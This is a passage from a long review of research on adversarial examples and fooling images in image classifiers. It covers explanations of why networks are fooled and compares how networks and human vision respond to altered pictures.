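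In their geometric alternative, the images in a data set fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly along the sheet yet tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. The tilt doesn't reduce accuracy if it is in a direction in which the training images hardly vary. They worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers, where stronger constraints on the weights during training reduced the tilt.

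The strongest support for the linear explanation of adversarial examples comes from untrained networks. If a network's score f is nearly linear around an image x, the distance to a change of sign is about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, the size of the score divided by its steepest slope. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so the score is small and the distance is roughly ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs and ‖x‖ is the overall magnitude of the image. For 150,528 inputs, that is about a quarter of one percent of the image's magnitude.

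Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that changes of about this size exist for most networks with random weights in which each layer is smaller than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step along the gradient is enough to find such a change in a two-layer network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to more layers and a wide range of layer sizes. They proved it by showing that such networks compute functions "very close to linear", much as Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed. They also found that very deep random networks have no adversarial examples, because they give nearly the same output for every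 input.

These proofs covered networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, not the convolutional networks used for images. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) largely extended them to convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove that for a convolutional network with random weights and two classes, a single gradient step changes the answer with at least 95% probability, again at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth units, which excludes max(0, y) but allows smoothed versions of it.

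"Most" in that title means most random draws of the weights. These proofs concern networks before any training, and in 2021 Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity. A network with random weights has learned no features, but it still has adversarial examples. Their existence alone therefore doesn't show that training picked out the wrong properties of images.

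Newer experiments support Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about dimension more than they support its critics. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each on one size. Smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool the networks trained on larger images. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images was about ten times smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. Tanay and Griffin, who saw no such effect, had enlarged small digits, which adds pixels but no detail, and had used a linear classifier. Either difference could explain their result.

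The same study is evidence against a more ambitious theory, that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. The proofs assume that the images of each class spread fairly evenly through the space of pixel arrays. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so with realistic numbers the proofs no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist. To get an estimate at all, they had to add many altered copies of each picture to their data. They conclude that more pixels make networks easier to fool, and that the cause could be the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

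The linear account is not a full explanation, because the network's nonlinearity around an image also matters. If the network were linear there, one step of the gradient sign method would be the best possible change, and taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, would gain nothing. In practice the repeated version works much better, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

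Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all pixel arrays that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a standard ImageNet network, they estimate that this set extends in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while photographs of one class vary in about 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, which would explain why a small change to any image can reach it. Across 18 networks, those more resistant to adversarial changes had smaller sets. Part of this result follows from the method, though. It starts each sample as random noise, which varies in every dimension, and adjusts it only until the network is confident. If a slight adjustment is enough, the samples still vary in nearly every dimension, so the high dimension and the short distance to the set measure much the same thing.

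Salvatore and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis suspect superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, so that the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. This would be consistent with the 2013 finding that single units are not especially meaningful. The most discussed rival explanation is that networks use patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. In very small models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the overlap changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they have shown only that adversarial training changes the overlap.

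## Unrecognizable images classified with near certainty, 2014

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (December 2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that a network would assign to a class with the highest possible confidence. They started from random noise or simple patterns, whereas an adversarial example is a slightly altered photograph. They had hoped the search would produce recognizable pictures, but most of the results look like television static or abstract designs. Networks still labeled them as lions, starfish or handwritten digits, often with more than 99% confidence.

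A network's confidence comes from the scores in its last layer. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

A network's confidence in a class depends only on how far that class's score is above the others. If one of 1,000 classes scores 8 points higher than the other 999, which are all tied, its confidence is 75%. With a 16-point lead, it is 99.99%. The networks had no class for "none of these", but near-equal scores would have served the same purpose by giving every class a confidence of about 0.1%.

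### How the search works

Nguyen and colleagues used a public copy of AlexNet, whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits.

They searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through random changes and selection. Their version, MAP-Elites, keeps one champion image for each class and repeats three steps:

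1. Pick a champion at random and make a copy with random changes.
2. Run the copy through the network and read off its confidence for every class.
3. If the copy beats the current champion of any class, put it in that champion's place.

An image that began as a candidate for the lizard class can therefore become the highest-scoring image for the bagel class. The search needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which repeated the experiments, gives a population of 400, so 5,000 generations on ImageNet amount to two million images, or about 2,000 per class.

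The random changes depend on how the algorithm encodes an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel has one gray value in a digit image and three color values in an ImageNet picture. These values start as random noise. Each has a 10% chance of changing at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Neighboring pixels change independently, so the images tend to stay noisy.

The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and computes its color. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that each CPPN draws a single picture when applied to every position. Its units compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. Feeding x into a Gaussian makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and feeding y into a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Evolution changes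 the CPPN's weights, connections and functions, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. CPPNs can draw recognizable things. Users of the website PicBreeder had evolved them by choosing the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's labels for the results often fit the names users gave them.

A third method, gradient ascent, uses the network's weights. If p is the network's confidence in the chosen class, each step changes the image x by

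x ← x + α ∂p/∂x

where α sets the step size. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopped at 99.99%. They reached it for mostly unrecognizable images. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step, or blurring the image, made the results more recognizable and usually lowered the confidence a little.

### How confident the networks were

On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they tested AlexNet next.

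| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence for the noisy images was low, but 45 of the 1,000 classes had a noisy image that it classified with over 99% confidence. The CPPN images received about the same confidence as real photographs, for which AlexNet's median was 60.3% over all 50,000 validation photographs and 86.7% over those it labeled correctly.

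CPPN images were least successful at fooling AlexNet in the dog and cat categories, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations but didn't test between them. AlexNet may have been harder to fool there because it was trained on so many dogs and cats. Or a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise the score for another, and two tied classes can't each score above 50%.

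The figure for noisy images was low more because the search was short than because AlexNet resisted being fooled by them. With the original settings, Gupta, Adami and Dolson got 25.89% for the direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs, close to the 2014 results. When they allowed 50,000 trial images per class, the direct encoding reached 99.91%. They also tested the newer networks ResNet-50, which is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it. Their own method, SPOOF, starts from a black image, changes one color value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence rises.

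| Median confidence after 50,000 trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN encoding | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Share of pixels that SPOOF changed | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

ViT-B/16, the newest of the three, took the fewest trials to fool with noise or scattered pixels.

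### Parts of an object without the object

Many CPPN images contain some feature of the class the network assigned them. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues admit that a person who hears the label can often see why the network chose it, though they say nobody would come up with it unprompted. A few images, such as the chain-link fence and the strawberry, resemble their class. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the images on people, so "unrecognizable" is their own judgment. Later researchers asked people to guess the machine's label.

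Slate (2015) drew a stronger conclusion, that "computer vision and human vision are nothing alike". The baseball image doesn't support that, because people also use red stitching to recognize a baseball. It shows that the stitching alone was enough for AlexNet, while a person also expects to see a ball.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this by how classifiers are trained. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, which only requires telling the classes apart. If nothing else in the training set has red stitching on white, the network can do well without learning that a baseball is round. The region of possible images it labels "baseball" may then be much larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside it gets high confidence however odd it looks. (*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) estimates the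 dimension of such regions.) A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when an image is improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because no such model then worked on images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

The variety of the images fits this explanation. They differed greatly between unrelated classes and looked alike for related ones, such as three kinds of lizard. Since imperceptible changes can switch a label, evolution could have produced a thousand nearly identical pictures with a thousand different labels instead. Separate runs also found different patterns for the same class, so each class had several sufficient cues. But once confidence is high, the search does not reward adding an object's other properties. Its results therefore show which cues are enough for a label and leave open what else the network uses when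 it classifies a real baseball.

### Whether networks learn the whole object

Many CPPN images repeat one element. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies to test whether the repetition raised the network's confidence. Confidence fell in many images, but only slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned the structure of a fox should be less confident when a picture shows many pairs of fox ears.

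The test shows that extra copies add to the score. It is weaker evidence that the network ignores how the parts fit together, since a network could respond to both the number of copies and their arrangement. Two of the three authors' later papers also complicate the conclusion.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched only among pictures that a separate image-generating network could draw. Many of the results showed a single coherent object, such as a centered table lamp, and the team wrote that this contradicted the 2014 hypothesis. To check that the coherence didn't come from the generator, they trained a classifier on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of pictures cut into quarters and rearranged. With the same generator, the search produced cut-up objects for the rearranged classes and often whole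 ones for the ordinary classes. This is good evidence that the generator can draw both whole and cut-up objects. However, that classifier was trained to tell whole pictures from rearranged ones, a task that encourages learning global structure and that ordinary classifiers aren't trained on.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat it as an open question whether the repeated parts in these images reflect only what the network has learned. They note that a search that changes pixels one by one can easily add another patch of shiny green skin to a "bell pepper", but has trouble arranging the patches into one pepper. The repetition may therefore come partly from the search.

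### Whether other networks give the same label

To see whether the images depended on one network's quirks, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and showed them to another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. For two copies of LeNet, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Agreement was lower between networks of different design. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the networks shared some cues, but much of each image was specific to the network it came from.

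Averaging the confidence of three networks didn't remove the problem. When the search optimized images for this average, the median confidence still reached 65.2% after 4,000 generations, and 231 classes had an image with a confidence of 90% or more.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

To test whether the missing "none of these" option was at fault, Nguyen and colleagues put the CPPN images into a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the evolution again.

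Retraining networks to recognize fooling images as a separate class failed on MNIST. The researchers repeatedly evolved new fooling images and added them to the training set until they had trained 15 networks, by which time these images made up about a quarter of the set. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth. On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only when the new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

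The retrained AlexNet had mostly learned to detect the style of CPPN images. When the team gave it 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It was therefore rejecting pictures in which people see an object, whereas a person rejects a fooling image because it shows none.

Even the ImageNet improvement may depend on the training procedure. After Gupta, Adami and Dolson fine-tuned their networks on fooling images, CPPN images still reached a median confidence of 83.97% on AlexNet. ResNet-50 became very resistant to directly encoded images, with a median confidence of 2.60%, but SPOOF still reached 99.72% on ResNet-50 when allowed three times as many trials.

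### Random noise and nearly blank images

Goodfellow and colleagues objected within weeks that evolutionary algorithms weren't needed to produce such images, except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it gave some digit more than 50% confidence in 98.35% of cases. A linear classifier did so in 59.8%, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks. Their linear account explains the high confidence, because in a linear model, moving twice as far from the data in the same direction doubles the winning score's lead, and softmax turns a large lead into near certainty.

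Getting noise classified as a chosen class is harder than getting it classified as any class at all. The maxout network classified nearly half of its noise images as 5s and none as 8s. But on CIFAR-10, adding one gradient step to the noise produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attribute the rich patterns in the evolved images to the search method. If they are right, the red stitching is one way to get the label "baseball", and noise with no visible stitching may be another. The explanation based on distinctive parts fits the CPPN images well but the noisy ones poorly.

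Softmax isn't the whole cause either, because networks that output a representation instead of class confidences can also be fooled. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested such networks, including a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone. Starting from a white image, they changed one value at a time and kept any change that brought the representation closer to a chosen target. For CLIP, the target was a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". After changes to about 440 of 150,528 values, the image matched its own caption better than 999 others in 94.1% of cases. Its average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. For DINOv3, the target was the average representation of a class's photographs, and the success rate was 85.8%. Images made for one of these two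 networks transferred only weakly to the other.

### Excess sensitivity and excess acceptance

Small perturbations and fooling images expose opposite faults. *Excess sensitivity* means that a network's answer changes when a person's does not, as with the ostrich pictures. *Excess acceptance* means that a network confidently assigns an image to a class although people see no such object in it. For example, if someone turned a photograph of a starfish into the orange and blue pattern, the network would still classify it as a starfish, but people would not. Either fault counts against the claim that networks and people have the same sensitivities and invariances.

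A classifier can be too sensitive to small changes without also accepting meaningless images, or the reverse. One that answers "starfish" to everything accepts any image, but small changes never alter its answer. One that recognizes only exact copies of its training photographs has the opposite fault. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested is close to this second case, since it was often wrong on adversarial digits but gave none of the noise images more than 50% confidence.

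The two faults also have different implications for whether networks and people use the same features. Excess sensitivity means that something people don't notice can change the network's classification, whereas excess acceptance can arise even if the network uses only features that people also use, as long as it requires fewer of them.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish too much sensitivity from too much invariance. They report being able to alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's internal activity. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally defines both faults for changes of limited size. Excess acceptance is the extreme case of too much invariance, in which no recognizable object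 remains.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a way to make such images from real photographs, by altering them heavily without changing a network's answer. With the largest changes, ResNet-152 still labeled every ImageNet picture correctly, while CLIP, used in place of a human viewer, got 33% right. With random noise of the same strength, CLIP got 61% right, so the alterations removed more of what CLIP relies on than noise did. CLIP is an imperfect substitute for a person, though.

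## Does a different answer imply different features?

Excess sensitivity and excess acceptance both concern the labels that networks give. Getting from labels to features takes an argument, which the papers of 2013 and 2014 make only in passing. Written out, it goes like this:

1. If a network used the same features as people, two images that people cannot tell apart would be nearly the same to the network.
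2. Some images that people cannot tell apart are very different to the network.
3. Therefore the network does not use the same features as people.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises and about how much the conclusion amounts to.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, disagrees with one paper's claim of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". By contrast, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that networks and people must process images differently, because researchers know of adversarial examples only for networks.

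Wichmann and Geirhos imagine a test set of adversarial images and odd viewpoints that would hardly affect people but could push a network's accuracy to zero. They also imagine a set of distorted photographs that people consistently get wrong and networks get right. They say that such a split would be impossible if people and networks recognized images similarly. That doesn't seem to follow, since a bird-watcher and a dog-show judge would also each get right what the other got wrong on a suitable set of birds and dogs. The adversarial images are harder to dismiss, because they can be made from almost any photograph and so don't depend on finding unusual ones.

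### Whether the fault lies in the final decision

A slight shift in a network's scores can change the label when two classes are nearly tied, so a changed label doesn't prove that the network represents the image very differently. The network could have features much like ours but a badly placed boundary between classes, in which case the second premise would be false even though the labels differ.

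Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested this by ignoring the label and changing the representation directly. They took a source image S, such as a car, and a guide image G, such as a dog. If φ(I) is the activity that image I produces in a chosen layer, they looked for the image I that solves

minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(G)‖² subject to every pixel value of I staying within δ of its value in S

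The altered image must still look like the car, but the activity it produces in the layer should be as close as possible to the dog's. The researchers usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 255, and when they inspected the altered images, they never saw the guide in them.

Most of the tests used Caffenet, a public network much like AlexNet. In its next-to-last layer, with δ = 10, the altered image was on average only 12% as far from the guide as the source was. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their own source than two photographs from the source's class typically are to each other. In 71% of 100 random pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors among the training images. Although the search did not optimize for labels, Caffenet gave the guide's label to 95% of the altered images and the source's label to none.

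Moving the decision boundary would not help much here, because any decision stage that reads this layer receives nearly the same pattern of activity for the altered car image as for the dog image. It would have to use that small difference to classify one as a car and the other as a dog.

These images are a special kind of adversarial example, so Sabour and colleagues also examined the kind that Szegedy and colleagues had made, which is designed only to change the label. They calculated what share of the units active for either the source or its altered copy were active for both.

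| Layer of Caffenet | Altered to imitate a guide image | Altered to change the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| Next-to-last layer | 12% | 39% |

In both kinds of adversarial image, the change starts small and grows from layer to layer, so the damage occurs well before the final decision. The table has no figure for two ordinary photographs of the same object, so it doesn't show how unusual 39% is. The representation of an image altered to imitate a guide is among those of natural images, while the representation of one altered only to change the label is usually some way from its nearest neighbors.

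The second premise therefore holds for Caffenet's inner layers as well as its labels. The cause of the problem is less clear. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on copies of Caffenet with random weights. The remaining distance in the next-to-last layer was again 12% when those weights were mutually orthogonal, and 26% when they were ordinary random weights. As with ordinary adversarial examples, the network's design, rather than anything it learned, may be responsible.

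The method also had failures. It often needed visible changes for handwritten digits and low-resolution images, and it did poorly on the next-to-last layer of a network retrained to recognize photographic styles.

### Whether the images are too improbable to matter

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are so rare that a test set practically never contains one. If so, a network and a person could use the same features on every picture either will ever see, and the first premise would require them to agree on images outside ordinary vision. Sabour and colleagues make a version of this point about the evolved fooling images. They don't find it surprising that a network trained on photographs has trouble with other kinds of images, because natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images.

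The objection has some force against fooling images, which look like nothing in the training set, but less against altered photographs. A picture can be rare and still help show which features someone uses. For example, showing someone a boathouse in a car park would help us find out whether they recognize it by the water around it, even though no such photograph exists.

A better version of the objection is that strange inputs push a system outside the range in which its features work normally. Sabour and colleagues checked for this in two layers. They fitted a flat surface to 15 of the 20 representations nearest the guide's and measured how well the altered image's representation fitted it. The fit was good, and a second test based on angles gave a similar result. The altered car is an improbable set of pixels, but by these measures it produces ordinary activity in these later layers, with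 no obvious sign that the network is outside its normal range.

Networks also fail on pictures that a camera can take. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which researchers searched for viewpoints of ordinary objects that would mislead eight networks. These networks usually get 70% to 80% of ImageNet photographs right, but most fell below 20% on the chosen viewpoints. People easily recognize the examples in the paper. Because the researchers chose the viewpoints to be difficult, the figures don't measure how often a network would fail on a random photograph.

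### What linear classifiers add

Linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth can't be the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging change to an image follows the signs of the classifier's weights, and they report that a person could not readily see any connection between that pattern and 3s or 7s.

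This counts against blaming deep networks in particular, but if anything it supports the inference from adversarial examples to different features. A linear classifier is simple enough that we can see from its weights which features it uses, and this one uses different features from people. So the inference's conclusion is true in the one case that is easy to check.

Depth may still make a difference. Sabour and colleagues replaced the mapping from pixels to a layer with its best linear approximation around the source image, then used that approximation to search for altered images. The distance to the guide image's representation never fell below 80% of its original value. When they searched with the actual mapping, the distance fell to half or less if δ was large enough, even in the second convolutional layer. Linearity may explain why labels flip easily, but it doesn't explain how an altered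 image of a car can have the representation of a dog.

### Searching a network and searching a brain

An attacker can use one backward pass through a network to compute how each of its 150,528 input values affects the error. Nobody can do this to a person. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human responses vary from one trial to the next, depend on what the person saw before, and provide no gradients. Changing one value at a time and having a person respond once per second would take about 42 hours for a single step of the search, and no single change would have a detectable effect. The evolutionary searches of 2014 did not use gradients, but they needed exact confidence scores for two million images.

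This makes the usual comparison uneven, because both networks and people are tested on images designed around the network's weaknesses. A network can also look robust when tested on images designed to fool a different network. In the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest changes that fooled network A rarely fooled network C. If we could search for such changes in A but not in C, we might have concluded that C had no adversarial examples. Each person's visual system might likewise have its own weaknesses that nobody can find without detailed measurements of that particular brain.

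Wichmann and Geirhos accept that whether people have adversarial examples is strictly unknown, but they think it exceedingly unlikely, a view they call the "crocodile conjecture". By changing each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range, they made a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe that no change within that limit would make a person see a crocodile. They do not count ambiguous pictures, hard pictures or visual illusions as counterexamples, because these work only for particular images, while a network's adversarial examples exist for arbitrary images.

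Some argue that people rely heavily on shape, which a tiny change can't alter much. This is plausible, but researchers once expected the same of networks. Kriegeskorte (2015), in a review of networks as models of the brain, wrote that the networks' high-level units appear to learn the shapes of faces, bodies and cars. A system's behavior on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how it will respond to images altered to fool it.

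The asymmetry matters less to the inference than it seems to. Even if every person has adversarial examples, the ostrich pictures still change AlexNet's answer and not ours. People and networks would then share a type of weakness, but they would not have the same sensitivities, because that requires responding to the same changes. The asymmetry does undermine the further claim that human vision has no adversarial examples.

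### Performance and competence

Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes the first premise. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, so their behavior makes them look more different from adults than they are.

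A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person sees the image on a screen, through an eye that is sharp only near the center of the gaze. Firestone notes that some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary display, so the person isn't shown them. If the screen or the eye hides a change, we learn nothing about what the mind would do with it. For all we know, he says, people could detect some of these patterns if they could see them. On this view, the first premise is reasonable only if the network and the person get the same information.

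Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the visual system. Firestone is interested in processing done by the mind, not the eye. But if a feature is a property that the whole visual system computes and uses, then a pattern the eye can't resolve is not one of our features, even if the brain could have used it. On that definition, a network that uses such patterns does have different features from ours, but the difference may only reflect the limits of the eye.

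The objection also doesn't cover changes that people can see. The altered digits of Goodfellow and colleagues are visibly covered in gray speckle, but people can still read them, and the limits of the screen and the eye don't explain why. Firestone himself says that such limits needn't account for all of people's resistance to adversarial images.

He applies the same distinction to fooling images. AlexNet must choose among 1,000 labels, none of which means "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". A person limited to those labels might also choose "crossword puzzle", and be confident that it was the best one available. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this with people in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. If AlexNet's 99% means only "the best of these options", excess acceptance is weaker evidence than it seemed. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a study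 of synthetic speech, argue that much of what people perceive is latent or something they cannot explicitly report, which makes it easy to misjudge how much human and machine perception overlap.

One of Firestone's examples suggests, though he doesn't intend it to, that people and networks use different features. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks shown the same patches get worse gradually, and the researchers who found this concluded that the two recognize objects in fundamentally different ways. But those patches had come from experiments on people. When Christina Funke and her colleagues used patches selected for the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021)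 warn more generally that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons. Firestone takes the network's sudden drop to show a shared style of processing, and considers it less important that people and networks need different patches. But if they need different patches, they probably find different features useful.

### Different features or additional ones

"Does not use the same features" can mean that the network has none of our features, or that it has some of them and others besides. Suppose a network decides between "chair" and "not chair" with the score

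score = s + n

where s measures a property that people also use and n one that they don't notice. A positive score means "chair". For some photograph, s = 5 and n = 2, so the score is 7. An invisible change leaves s alone and moves n to −9, and the score becomes −4. The answer flips although the network still computes s correctly. Adversarial examples therefore show that a network is sensitive to something that people are not. They don't show that it shares nothing with us.

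The difference in features may even be slight. By the same argument, digit networks A and C have different features too, although they differ in little except their training images. People are a more distant case, because enlarging the changes often made C fail as well, while people can read digits altered much more than that.

The results of Sabour and colleagues limit how much can be shared in the later layers. If many units there computed human features, their activity would have stayed the same when the car image was altered, and the overall pattern could not have come so close to the dog's. A unit that responds to dog faces in photographs, and also to an altered car, matches our idea of a dog face only on photographs. The early layers, with their familiar edge filters, are a better place to look for shared features. With δ = 10, the altered image's distance from the guide in the second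 convolutional layer fell only to 66% of its original value.

The results from 2013 and 2014 are consistent with the claim that networks and people give the same answers to ordinary photographs, because altered photographs and evolved patterns are not ordinary photographs. They are direct evidence against the claim that networks and people have the same sensitivities and invariances, though the evidence from the evolved patterns, known as fooling images, depends on how we interpret the network's confidence.

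Adversarial examples only indirectly challenge the claim that networks and the brain share an arrangement of images. The 2014 brain comparisons used unaltered pictures, and their results still hold for those pictures. If someone added the altered car to the set, its representation in a network such as Caffenet would be next to the dog's, while in IT cortex it would presumably be next to the original car's.

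### What each objection calls for

| Objection | Observation that would help to settle it |
| --- | --- |
| The fault lies in the final decision | Train a new decision stage on the same layers and search again for adversarial images |
| The images are too improbable to matter | Find out whether the properties that adversarial changes exploit also drive answers on unaltered photographs |
| Linear classifiers and random networks have the same weakness | Keep the design fixed, change only the training, and see whether the weakness shrinks |
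| Nobody can search a brain | Build images on models closer to human vision, and give people the choice between banana and crocodile at a 1% limit |
| The eye cannot resolve the change | Pass the images through a model of the retina during the search, or use changes large enough to see, and then test people |
| The network has our features plus others | Remove the features that tiny changes can alter, and see how well the network does with the rest |

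## Whether people are fooled by the same images, from 2018

Images altered to fool one network often fool others, so an attacker may be able to fool people too, even though nobody can search a person's visual system pixel by pixel. Researchers can test this by showing such images to people. If images that fool many networks also mislead people, people respond to at least some of the properties that the alterations exploit.

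### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each change on ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the image increasingly toward its edges, much as the eye does when someone looks at the center, so that the changes would not rely on detail a person could not see. The perturbation size was 32 on the 255-step brightness scale, about an eighth of the full range. People could see the changes, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that anyone with time to look would still name the original object.

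The 38 participants had to tell dogs from cats, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, to cut short processing of the picture. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. With a longer look, people would make so few mistakes that a small influence on their answers would be hard to detect. Elsayed and colleagues also expected the short display to limit feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones, a kind of feedback their networks lacked.

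People made more mistakes on altered pictures than on unaltered ones. The changes might simply have degraded the pictures, so the team also tested each perturbation upside down. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the object. Upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations, although the difference for spiders and snakes was only borderline significant. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the overall difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

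Another control gives better evidence. For the pair dog and cat, for example, the team took a picture of something else, such as an airplane, altered it toward one of the two classes with a perturbation size of 40, and made people choose between them. If the perturbation only degraded the picture, people would have no reason to prefer either answer. With all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class significantly more than half the time, so the perturbations must contain something that people associate with that class. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often broke up the edges of objects, added new edges, or changed textures, but did not test which of these changes mattered.

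Some of the extra errors on dogs and cats may have occurred because the perturbations partly hid the parts of the animal that people needed to see, as Veerabadran and colleagues accept. When they gave 50 people unlimited time with such pictures, the error rate was still 13.5% with the intended perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Hidden features don't explain the airplane result, because those pictures contained no dog or cat.

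Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time helps people. Feedback within the brain may make human vision more robust. Or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that nobody can find using networks that lack feedback. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Guessing the machine's label

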